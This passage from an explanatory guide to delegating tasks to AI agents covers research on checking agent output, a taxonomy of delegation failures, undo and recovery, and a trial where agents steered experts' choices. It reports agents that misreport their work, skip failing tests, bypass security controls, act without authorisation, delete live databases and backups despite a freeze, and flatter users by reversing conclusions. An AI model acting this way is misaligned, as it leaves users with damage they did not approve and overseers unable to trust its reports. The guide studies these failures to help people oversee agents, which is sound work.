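| An approved charge of 60 and a cancelled charge of 25 | 60 | 60 |
| An approved charge of 60 and a refund of 60 | 0 | 60 |

Rerunning the example supplied with the task doesn't reveal the error, and asking the agent to "check the code" doesn't tell it where to look. Testing a cancelled charge is a better idea, since the requirements cover cancellations, but the faulty code passes that test too. Testing a charge with an equal refund exposes the error because the balance should be zero, and anyone can see without arithmetic that 60 is wrong. A refund of 20 would also have exposed the error, but less obviously.

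Billing was the easiest of the six tasks, and 9 of 12 participants resolved its defect. The hardest was a timetable task in which the code had to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's version also merged back-to-back classes. Testing it with one class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 would have revealed the defect, but only 1 of 12 participants resolved it. The overall figure of 39 percent therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

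### Confidence, time and skill

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.08 on the timetable task, where almost everyone missed the defect, and 4.50 on the billing task, where most people found it. Seeing their results after the first three tasks didn't significantly change how confident participants were in the second half. Ruth's manager would therefore learn very little about the taxi by asking whether she is sure about the claim.

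Ratings of thoroughness were a bit more useful. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative, because people use the scale differently.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that gap is probably time spent repairing the code, so it doesn't show that participants would have caught the missed defects with five more minutes. People who caught a defect also spent 62 percent of the task not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, but a keyboard log can't rule out that their attention had wandered. Measures of gaze and heart rate didn't reliably separate success from failure.

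Skill in Python helped. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Someone who delegates every day may get better at delegating without getting better at checking the work.

### How long a warning lasts

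In an interview before the experiment, one person told Dissanayake and colleagues that catching an AI citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". The experiment suggests this effect is brief. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

This finding is tentative. Only six people contributed the 11 cases, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Overall, participants caught about as many silent defects before encountering a visible failure as after. Stronger evidence would require many more people and an experiment that deliberately varied the length of the gap.

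If vigilance does fade this fast, it will be a bigger problem outside the laboratory. The agent in the study initially produced faulty code in four of six tasks, whereas a good agent might process twenty claims correctly before it misreads a taxi receipt. By then, Ruth will have had no recent reason to look closely. Felder and colleagues cite longer-term evidence that developers who repeatedly review agents' code changes approve more of them and write fewer comments on individual lines, though this could also mean that the agents' work had improved.

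Participants improved during the session, resolving 28 percent of silent defects in the first half and 51 percent in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice, the results they saw at the halfway point, or both may explain this. After failing a task that seemed to have gone well, one participant suspected "a trap in the questions". Ruth would rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells her about an error that the accounts department has also missed.

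The study has other limits when applied to her situation. The tasks were shorter than real work, and each contained exactly one defect, which the researchers had written in advance. Real work may contain several defects or none. Current agents are also more capable than the controlled one in the experiment. Little depended on the results, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth more effort, so people might check real work more carefully.

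### Judging small pieces

One proposed remedy is to give reviewers less to read by having them check a few assertions instead of the whole program. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true of a program's result, such as that a list is in order. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-generated assertion, and asked whether the assertion was right.

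Participants accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way. They took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

These rates make approval weak evidence that an assertion is correct. Suppose 90 percent of an agent's assertions are correct. A reviewer like the average participant will accept 66.5 correct assertions and 5.1 incorrect ones in every 100. An accepted assertion is then 93 percent likely to be correct, compared with 90 percent before review. The reviewer also rejects many correct assertions, which make up 83 percent of all rejections.

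Explanations in plain English didn't help overall. People were less accurate with incomplete explanations, which left out a condition in the assertion, than with exact ones, and more confident than with no explanation. For Ruth, an incomplete explanation would be a summary such as "Converted foreign receipts to euros", which is true of the hotel but doesn't mention the taxi.

Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud. Those who decided that an assertion was wrong often worked through a counterexample, a specific case in which it would fail, but mostly after becoming suspicious. Judgements that relied on intuition were wrong 7 times out of 12. It would make more sense to look for a counterexample before forming an opinion, even if the assertion looks fine.

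The assertions came from older models, but the study is about people's ability to judge them, which a newer model doesn't improve. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced programmers judged better, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues did. The tasks may explain the difference, since people could run their own tests in one study and could only read in the other.

### The work of checking

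Timing the agent doesn't measure the effort people spend checking its work. Fan, Liu and colleagues call this effort verification load and studied it in *When Help Hurts*, presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, 60 participants did three Python tasks with suggestions in the code, a chat window, a structured form for prompts, or no AI. All three interfaces used the same model. The researchers estimated verification load from failed runs, the time until the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switches between activities.

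AI assistance lowered overall workload, saved time and improved correctness. But workload varied with the interface and statistically accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue from task to task. This doesn't prove that checking caused the fatigue, because a harder task can increase both workload and fatigue. The study also covered small tasks, mostly in a single session.

In contrast, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased workload, regardless of the code's length or the reader's experience. The two findings are compatible because these participants had to understand code rather than write it. An assistant that writes code replaces a large task with a smaller one, but someone who reads an assistant's explanation still has to understand the code, and must also compare the explanation with their own understanding. Users checking an agent's finished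 work are in the same position as these readers.

Responsibility for the result adds to the effort of checking it. A practitioner in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) checked results line by line because "I'm accountable for it", and found the work harder with AI. Felder and colleagues cite a study in which checking took 22.4 percent of the session.

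Some of this load is useful. Fan and colleagues' index includes pauses, and the participants who resolved silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* spent more of their time not typing. An interface that eliminated the pauses might score better on the index but let more defects through. Concrete tests are a more promising way to reduce the load. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), participants reported less mental demand and effort when the assistant gave them test cases to judge the code by. They had fewer suggestions to evaluate and specific cases to reason about.

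### A procedure for checking

The 43 missed defects suggest that Ruth should first name what could be wrong, then find evidence that would show it, then interpret that evidence, and finally decide what to leave unchecked.

She can identify the risks by going through her instructions and asking how the agent could have broken each one without the claim looking odd. Unusual items deserve the most suspicion. In her folder, these are the foreign purchases, the suspected duplicates and anything the agent left out.

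Good evidence would look different if the fault were present, and it doesn't depend on the agent having avoided that fault. If Ruth asks the agent to list every receipt it converted from kroner, the taxi receipt won't be on the list, because the agent treated the fare as euros. She should instead choose the purchases by the dates of the trip and compare them with her card statement.

| What could be wrong | Evidence that would show it | What Ruth should find if the claim is right |
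|---|---|---|
| An amount is in the wrong currency | The card statement for the days in Copenhagen | Amounts that agree to within a few percent |
| The agent skipped some files | The numbers of files claimed, set aside as duplicates and left out | A sum of 140 |
| A purchase appears twice | The claim, sorted by vendor and amount | No matching pairs, except purchases she did make twice |
| The agent left out something the policy covers | The list of exclusions, next to the policy | A rule that justifies each exclusion |

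The agent can prepare most of this material, as long as Ruth picks the risk and looks at the original documents herself.

Targeted checks are much more efficient than opening receipts at random. Suppose three of the 140 amounts are wrong, all among the nine purchases from Copenhagen. If Ruth opens 12 receipts at random, she has a 24 percent chance of seeing at least one error. She would have to open 88 to raise that chance to 95 percent. Comparing the nine Copenhagen purchases with her card statement would reveal all three. A random sample is still useful for finding widespread errors she hasn't thought of. If 28 of the amounts were wrong, 12 random receipts would include at least one of them 94 percent of the time.

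The result is easier to interpret if she decides what it should be before she looks. The card statement shows 32 euros for the taxi, but the claim shows 240. She should treat the difference as an error until she has confirmed another reason for it, such as the card company splitting the payment. After correcting the row, she should repeat the comparison and look for other receipts with no currency, since the agent may have misread those too.

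For the last decision, Ruth can use the earlier rule, which weighs the time a check takes against the loss it is likely to prevent. Rerunning the supplied billing example can't find the refund error, so it isn't worth a few seconds for that purpose. If Ruth thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a 200-euro currency error, and checking the card statement would reveal it nine times in ten, that check is worth up to 18 euros of her time. Looking for a duplicated 3-euro coffee would be worth a few cents, so she can skip it. She has to decide for herself whether a doubtful breakfast is worth claiming, because no test can settle that.

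If several people share the work, one of them has to be responsible for checking it. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials for a university course, recommends assigning the checking to a named tutor who knows the subject and counting the time as part of that tutor's workload. It also recommends logging how long each item took to check and what changed as a result. Ruth could keep a similar log with one line per claim. If she spent 20 minutes on a claim in January and corrected three rows, but by June spends two minutes and corrects none, either the agent has improved or she is no longer checking carefully. She can find out which by spending 20 minutes on the next claim.

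## Recognising failures and undoing their effects

Ruth's log of corrected rows records one kind of failure, a wrong entry in the claim. Her agent could also get every entry right but submit the claim when she wanted a draft, or use up her monthly allowance on one illegible receipt. Mittal and colleagues call these delegation failures, meaning that an agent doesn't handle a task the way the user expects it to. A task can succeed and still contain a delegation failure. A problem that the agent wasn't capable of solving doesn't count as one.

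### Seven groups of failures

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI, dated between January 2025 and June 2026. They drafted categories from 120 posts that described a failure, then had a language model search larger samples for failures that didn't fit them. This search added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups. In another pass, a model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts.

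Each example below is either a paraphrase of a single post or a scenario that a model composed from several posts. Mittal and colleagues don't list signs for each group, but the examples suggest some.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example | Sign a user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | An agent adding languages to an app "thinks" for half an hour, uses up the day's allowance and edits nothing | Time and cost rise while the files stay the same |
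| Adherence | 26.8% | An agent with orders to fix two errors and touch nothing else rewrites much of the project | The list of changes is much longer than the request implies |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | An agent reports that it has created a document, but the file is empty | The file's size or contents contradict the report |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | An agent makes some small code changes, then uploads them to a shared copy without asking | A change appears outside the place where the user expected the agent to work |
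| Social norms | 6.8% | An agent reverses the conclusion of a research report because the user sounds doubtful | The conclusion changes but the evidence doesn't |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The text an agent extracts from a scanned contract includes a stranger's address and phone number | The output contains personal details that the input did not |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | An agent that should make failing tests pass marks them to be skipped | The failures disappear, but fewer tests run |

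Four of the 23 categories account for half of the reported failures. In these, the agent kept running without making progress (15.4 percent), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0 percent), departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had accepted (11.5 percent), or misreported what it did (10.3 percent).

A failure's category can depend on what the user said beforehand. If Ruth's agent submits the claim after she wrote "don't submit it", it has ignored an instruction. If they had agreed on a plan that ended with a draft, it has departed from the plan. If she never mentioned submitting, it has taken a consequential step without asking, a category that accounts for 4.2 percent of the reports. The damage is the same in each case, but the best way to prevent a repeat may differ.

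### Why the shares are not rates

The 15.4 percent is the share of reported failures in which agents stalled. Nobody counted the tasks that went well, so it doesn't show how often agents stall across all tasks. The 4,367 posts make up 2.7 percent of all 163,487, but this isn't a failure rate either, because most posts on these forums don't report on a particular task.

People can also report only the failures they notice, and they are more likely to post about the unusual or infuriating ones. The forums lean heavily towards programming, and two of them supplied 57 percent of the posts. The labelling model was usually right when it flagged a failure, but in a test it missed about a third of the failures that human readers had identified.

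A survey by the same researchers shows that the Reddit shares would be misleading as estimates of how common each failure is. Needless flattery and apology made up 1.3 percent of the Reddit failures, yet 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Exposure of information made up 2.5 percent, but only 1 of 14 people had experienced it. Across all 23 categories, the ranking on Reddit had almost no relation to the ranking in the survey.

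### What users notice and remember

The survey covered 73 people in July and August 2026, nearly all of them frequent users of agents. Each person read descriptions and short scenarios for five categories of failure. For each category, they said whether they had experienced such a failure and rated how serious and how easy to notice it was. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category.

People tended to judge more severe failures harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability across the categories. Bypassing a security control was rated most severe, at about 4.2 out of 5, and was among the hardest to notice. An agent's false claims about which tools it has were rated least severe, at 1.8.

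Part of this relationship may come from unfamiliarity. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who could only imagine it, and few had experienced the most severe kinds. But ratings from people with experience can also make failures seem easier to notice than they are, because people know they have experienced a failure only if they noticed it. A user who didn't notice their agent switching off a security control would have said they had never experienced that failure. At the least, Ruth shouldn't assume that she will notice a serious failure.

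Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked participants about a time they had used an agent and whether anything had gone wrong. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, participants recognised failures from all 23. How often people mentioned a category unprompted had no relation to how often they recognised it. The comparison somewhat favours recognition, since the opening question asked for a single occasion and a vivid scenario may lead people to see resemblances. It still suggests that "did anything go wrong?" is a weak question to ask after a delegated task. Ruth would do better to go through the seven groups one by one.

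Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31.4 to 20.7 percent of monthly complaints on Reddit, while the share of termination and resource failures rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, so people give them larger tasks with more opportunity to waste time and money. That is plausible, but the shares must add up to 100 percent, so a fall in one group raises the others even if they are no more common. Users also complain about stalled agents, but the researchers' search found only three papers on preventing idle running, none of them about an agent working on a user's behalf.

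### When an agent misreports its work

Misrepresentation covers false reports about what the agent did, the state of the files and services it works with, the tools it has, and the sources it cites. Some reports claim that a task is done when it isn't, which hides the failure. In one scenario, an agent insisted that a new piece of code was in use and named the line that called it, but that line was only a comment. Other reports understate what the agent can do, which may persuade the user to give up on something that would have worked. An agent with access to a calendar, for example, told its user that it could only read events, then created one a few messages later.

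In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit wrongly told a user that a deletion could not be undone. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an application. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's posts. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore it. On 19 July, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding recoverable data.

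The agent's false statement about the rollback doesn't show that it meant to deceive Lemkin. Fortune reports that he thought it might have made the answer up or not known about the recovery options. The agent also apologised for "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had panicked. This explanation deserves no more trust than the statement about the rollback, because the same system produced both and Lemkin could check only the statement about the rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, and his confirmation is better evidence that it happened. Lemkin told Fortune that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's account.

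### Regret after a successful task

People may also want to undo something an agent did competently. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) calls this delegation regret, where users accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their authorisation.

Twenty computer science students each did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. In one task, the agent had to write and send an email to a professor. It sent the email without showing the students a draft, and all 20 named this as a concern. In another task, it had to identify which file to hand in as a final assignment. The students rated both tasks from 1 to 5.

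| Average rating | Sending the email | Choosing the assignment file |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 3.70 | 4.80 |
| Trust in the agent | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| Wish for the agent to ask first | 4.65 | 2.40 |

Pochampally and colleagues considered the assignment the higher-stakes task, so high stakes alone can't explain the demand for approval. They suspect that people want to approve actions that are irreversible and visible to others. Sending an email is both, whereas the student could still reject the suggested file before handing it in. But the researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed in other ways.

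The case for treating regret as a separate reaction is weaker than the case for showing people a draft. The email task received the lowest success rating of the five, so some students may have disliked the email itself. The researchers also inferred regret from written comments instead of measuring it directly. And the task was to send the email, so the agent hadn't disobeyed anyone. One student thought the agent should have let a person review the email first, even though the student had "prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written". Users can therefore authorise more than they would accept once they see the result. Eight of the 20 students were also surprised by a small side effect, when the agent saved a schedule as a file on the computer, although the schedule was useful.

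A much larger study of OpenClaw also found a difference between what the agent delivers and how people feel about overseeing it. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, a model labelled 73,093 Reddit posts from January to April 2026 by the value at stake, such as autonomy or affordability, and by whether the agent had supported that value. It had in 54.6 percent of the posts. About 45,000 posts also described a consequence for the user:

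| What the post described | Posts in which the agent supported the user's value |
|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 76.1% |
| Whether the task got done | 67.7% |
| Money and other resources | 34.7% |
| The work of supervising | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk | 10.7% |

The contrast comes partly from the labels, since a post about exposure to risk is almost by definition a complaint. One person may also have written many of the posts. The study's distinction between gates, records and requests is more useful. A gate is a limit the user sets before the run, a record is something the user reads afterwards, and a request is something the user has to answer during the run. Users had few complaints about gates and records, but they objected to requests that repeated a settled question or appeared on a screen where they couldn't answer. One user had reduced oversight to a single gate, "nothing sends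 without a human", which would have prevented the students' regret.

### Recovering from a failure

Telling a chatbot about its mistake is often enough. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports productive outcomes in 76.8 percent of the conversations where users corrected a factual error. But an agent may also have changed something outside the conversation, and correcting the agent in the chat doesn't undo that change.

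Suppose Ruth asked for a draft, and the agent reports, "Draft saved and duplicates tidied." In fact, it has submitted the claim with the taxi at 240 euros, deleted a receipt it took for a duplicate, and emailed the Copenhagen hotel for a copy of the bill.

Ruth should first find out what happened, using records the agent didn't write. The portal shows a submitted claim, her Sent folder shows the email, and her receipts folder contains 139 files instead of 140. The activity log is more reliable than the agent's summary if the harness records each action as it runs. But the log may show only that the agent ran a script, so she still has to look at the folder to see what the script did. After a failure, one participant in Mittal and colleagues' study now always reviews the actual changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

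Ruth should also copy the log and the conversation somewhere safe before she undoes anything, because a rollback can remove the evidence along with the damage. The Stack quotes Replit as saying that its rollback covers the conversation with the AI as well as edits and database changes.

The next step is to contain the failure, though this has to come first if the agent is still running. Ruth stops the agent, disconnects it from the portal and her email, and cancels anything it has scheduled. She also asks the accounts department to hold the claim. Pending actions are easy to overlook. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, an attacker tricked a trading agent into moving funds, and nobody saw the queued instructions until about 106,200 dollars in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. Ruth shouldn't ask the agent to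 fix the problem yet, because its attempt could overwrite something she needs.

Then she reverses what she can. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring a situation exactly:

- Something has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

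The deleted receipt meets all three conditions if Ruth's storage service keeps deleted files. The claim does not meet them all if only the accounts department can withdraw it. The email does not meet them all because the hotel has received it, and deleting it from the Sent folder would remove only Ruth's copy.

Deciding whether an action is reversible is harder than these conditions suggest. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use, on a five-level scale from no effect to irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 with help from an AI system. His ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools, and he rated 67 of the other 73 as harder to undo. The disagreements were partly about who might have seen a change and who had the authority to reverse it, so a product's "reversible" label may rest on assumptions that don't hold for its user.

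When Ruth can't reverse the effects of an action, she has to make up for them with another action. She sends the accounts department a corrected claim and tells the hotel that she no longer needs the bill. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback preview that would help here. It lists the steps the system would restore and marks the effects it cannot undo automatically, so the user doesn't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

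Repairs can also cause new failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security analysis in which rolling back an agent led to a double payment. This can happen when a rollback erases the agent's record of a payment without reversing the payment itself, so the agent pays again. If Ruth restores her agent to a point before the submission, she has to tell it that the company already has a claim.

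Editing a mistake out of the agent's record can do harm even without a rollback. In one experiment in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), agents got 50 percent of their remaining targets right when they could see the unedited record of a mistake, but 44 percent when researchers changed the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value itself. Ruth should therefore tell the agent what went wrong and which parts she has fixed, instead of erasing the mistake from its history.

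If the agent helps with the repair, the user needs to check that work too. In *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, human reviewers checked whether the wrong values were correct again, and whether the agent had explained the error and obtained the user's agreement before changing anything. They also checked whether the agent's statements matched its tool results, and whether it had made any other changes without agreement.

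Finally, Ruth changes the instructions or permissions for the next claim. Mittal and colleagues' participants most often proposed new instructions, which made up 36 percent of the longer-term remedies from people who had experienced the failure. They tended to propose tighter permissions for overstepped boundaries and more manual checking for misreporting. The survey doesn't show which remedies worked, because nobody checked whether the failures came back.

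A new instruction makes sense if Ruth never told the agent not to submit. If she did, repeating the instruction relies on the agent obeying it, which it has just failed to do. Lemkin says he told Replit's agent eleven times in capital letters not to do what it did. Replit's remedies included automatically separating the development database from the live one, which protects the live data even when the agent ignores an instruction. Similarly, Ruth could give her agent an account that can save drafts but not submit them.

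### Keeping an undo available

Reversing a change is possible only if something saved the earlier state before the agent acted. A product can also hold an action back until someone has had a chance to stop it. The usual arrangements differ in what they protect:

| Arrangement | What it does | Where it helps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Saves the whole working state at one moment and returns to it all at once | Widespread damage to files or a database | It erases good work done since, and it can't recall emails or payments |
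| Version history | Keeps earlier versions of each file or record | One bad change among many good ones | It covers only some files, expires, or is open to deletion by the agent |
| Staged draft | Lets the agent prepare an action that a person releases | Emails, claims and anything else that others will see | The person releases it without reading it, or the draft disappears |
| Delayed sending | Holds an action for a fixed time, then carries it out | Messages where a mistake does little harm | Nobody looks in time |

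Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's mistake after someone else has kept working. An agent edited a text file, and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed the agent's edit but also erased the person's work in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit kept the later work. When both had changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The tests used a few small, artificial files, so they show that a successful undo can destroy good work but don't measure how often this happens.

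The latest checkpoint may also already contain the error, so *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) treats choosing a saved state as a separate problem from restoring it. Suppose Ruth's agent saves a checkpoint after every 20 receipts and misreads the taxi at receipt 57. If she discovers this at the end, the last clean checkpoint is the one after receipt 40, and going back to it discards the work on the 100 receipts that followed. Correcting one row is far quicker. Going back would make more sense if the agent had misread every foreign receipt from number 41 onwards. Some systems also try to preserve what the agent learned. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and files together, but keeps information from earlier attempts for the agent to use when it continues.

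A saved copy is no help if the agent can delete it too. In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's cache when it deleted an entire section of the drive, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts at recovery largely failed. Ruth should keep a copy of her receipts somewhere the agent has no permission to change.

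Staged drafts avoid most of these difficulties because nothing has happened yet, but the draft has to be stored safely. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in plain text boxes came back intact in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested but was lost in Safari. Unsaved text in boxes that allow formatting was lost in all three browsers. A form that saved after every change preserved the full text each time. If the agent leaves an expense claim open in a browser window without saving it, Ruth may have nothing to review.

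Delayed sending takes less effort from the user than a draft, but it stops fewer mistakes. Suppose Ruth would spot the mistake in six out of ten faulty messages she reads. If she looks at a held message within ten minutes half the time, a ten-minute delay stops 30 percent of the faulty messages. If she looks within an hour nine times in ten, an hour's delay stops 54 percent. A draft stops 60 percent because it isn't sent until she has read it, but correct messages have to wait for her too. An hour's delay is nearly as good as a draft for a note to the hotel, but Ruth should still keep the claim as a draft.

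## Keeping judgment and skill while delegating

So far, Ruth has only had to repair mistakes, such as a taxi fare in the wrong currency or a claim that the agent submitted too early. But some choices have no right answer to check against. Suppose her manager asks her to recommend, based on the year's receipts, whether the company should keep sending people to Copenhagen. She could judge the trips by sales per visit or by sales per euro spent, and a competent analyst could defend either. If the agent proposes sales per visit and Ruth agrees, it has helped decide what "worth the money" means. When she delegated the expense claim, establishing the goal was the only stage of Norman's cycle that stayed entirely with her, but here the agent helps with that stage too.

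### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People usually assume that experts who delegate to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference a programme made, spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend its advisory service for members to every farm or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but the board hadn't defined productivity.

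The participants were well qualified on paper. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, 65 percent had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and all had passed a test of causal inference. They had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation:

- They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost.
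- They could compare how farms changed after enrolling with how other farms changed over the same period, or compare the two groups' levels directly and adjust for other differences.
- They could estimate the effect on the farms that enrolled or on the whole membership.
- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about any of this, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study, reports that none guessed.

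They chose the agent's option on 86 percent of the four analytical decisions, where chance would give 50 percent. Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four estimates, each comparing what people did when the agent leaned one way with what they did when it leaned the other:

| What the agent's lean might influence | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which analytical option people chose | +72 percentage points | below 0.001 |
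| Which policy they recommended | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether they recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Whether they abandoned a side they had already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The 72-point difference follows from the 86 percent figure. If people follow the agent 86 percent of the time, about 86 percent choose an option when the agent recommends it and about 14 percent choose it when the agent recommends against it, a difference of 72 points.

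The effect on the recommendation was not statistically significant. Each participant made only one recommendation, so 50 people are too few to distinguish a modest direct influence from none. But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues had not preregistered, the agent's four or five leans, each set by a coin flip, were enough to correctly predict 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

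Registering a study means publishing the planned analysis so that researchers can't choose one afterwards to suit the results. KIberblick reports that this study was registered after the first 17 participants, a third of the sample, had started. Late registration could hardly explain a 72-point effect, but it is another reason not to rely on the borderline results.

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

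### Deference or persuasion

The coin flips contained no information about farming, so analysts who end up on whichever side the coin selected are contributing little judgement of their own. This is the argument for reading the result as lost control. The agent stated its position before the participant had taken one on 77 percent of the decisions. On 39 percent, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Of the people who did have a view, 60 percent switched when the agent disagreed. Subtracting the 53-point effect implies that only about 7 percent switched when it agreed. The 60 percent probably rests on a few dozen decisions at most, since people so rarely took a side first.

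The other reading is that participants accepted a sound argument on a close call. Herdağdelen and colleagues chose decisions with two defensible options, so an analyst who heard a good case for one had little reason to spend another twenty minutes building an equally good one for the other. Under the earlier rule for checking, the loss from picking the "wrong" option looks close to zero. People also adopt arguments from competent colleagues, and the trial had no group with a human adviser for comparison. Someone persuaded by an argument will naturally repeat it when asked to justify a choice, without saying who suggested it.

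Participants were not obviously mistaken to call the recommendation their own, either, because the agent's direct effect on it was small and uncertain. They may also have done better with the agent. According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), serious errors of method or coding appeared in 55 percent of the same analyses done without AI, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. However, only 11 people worked without AI, and 新智元 reports that they chose to, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

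An analyst can reasonably defend any one of these four choices by saying that the case for it was sound, but that defence is weaker for all four together. Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the threshold is only 3 to 4 percent. An analyst who treats every choice as too close to worry about can therefore let the agent decide the recommendation without ever discussing it. The agent's lean isn't random in ordinary use either. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned position chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If ten teams use that agent and reach the same conclusion, a reader may count ten independent judgements where there was mostly one. IT之家 says the researchers warn about this "false consensus".

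The trial can't separate persuasion from deference, as Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge when they write "whether they were persuaded or went along". A few changes to its design could:

| Change | What people would do if they weigh the case | What they would do if they defer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent argues for an option with a serious flaw | Follow it much less often | Follow it nearly as often |
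| The agent makes the best case for both options, then names its preference | Choose according to their own priorities, with little regard to the preference | Keep choosing the preferred option |
| The agent names its preference without giving a reason | Seldom follow it | Follow it about as often as before |

It would also help to tell some participants, before they chose, how much each option would change the result. People who had been saving effort because they thought the choice unimportant should then examine the options more closely, while people who defer out of habit may not.

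Studies from other fields differ on how readily people accept AI advice. *KI beeinflusst Auswahl von Aktienfonds*, a German news report, describes an experiment with 3,700 people in which an AI could help investors choose a fund or steer them to the worse one, so some people evidently accept poor advice. But DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports that 372 Danish family doctors, judging the risk of a urinary tract infection, found an AI diagnosis less persuasive than an equally informative rapid test. These doctors had a familiar alternative and years of experience with similar cases, whereas the analysts knew their methods but were new to farming and heard one well-made argument.

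Experience alone gives little protection. In the trial, research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how much people followed the agent. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an older experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the estate agents as much as the students, but the estate agents mostly denied it, while the students admitted it.

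### How overseeing might wear people down

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* covers about an hour. Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with what happens over months and years. Bainbridge had observed that automation leaves operators least prepared for the moments when they are most needed, and Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents with the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument goes roughly like this:

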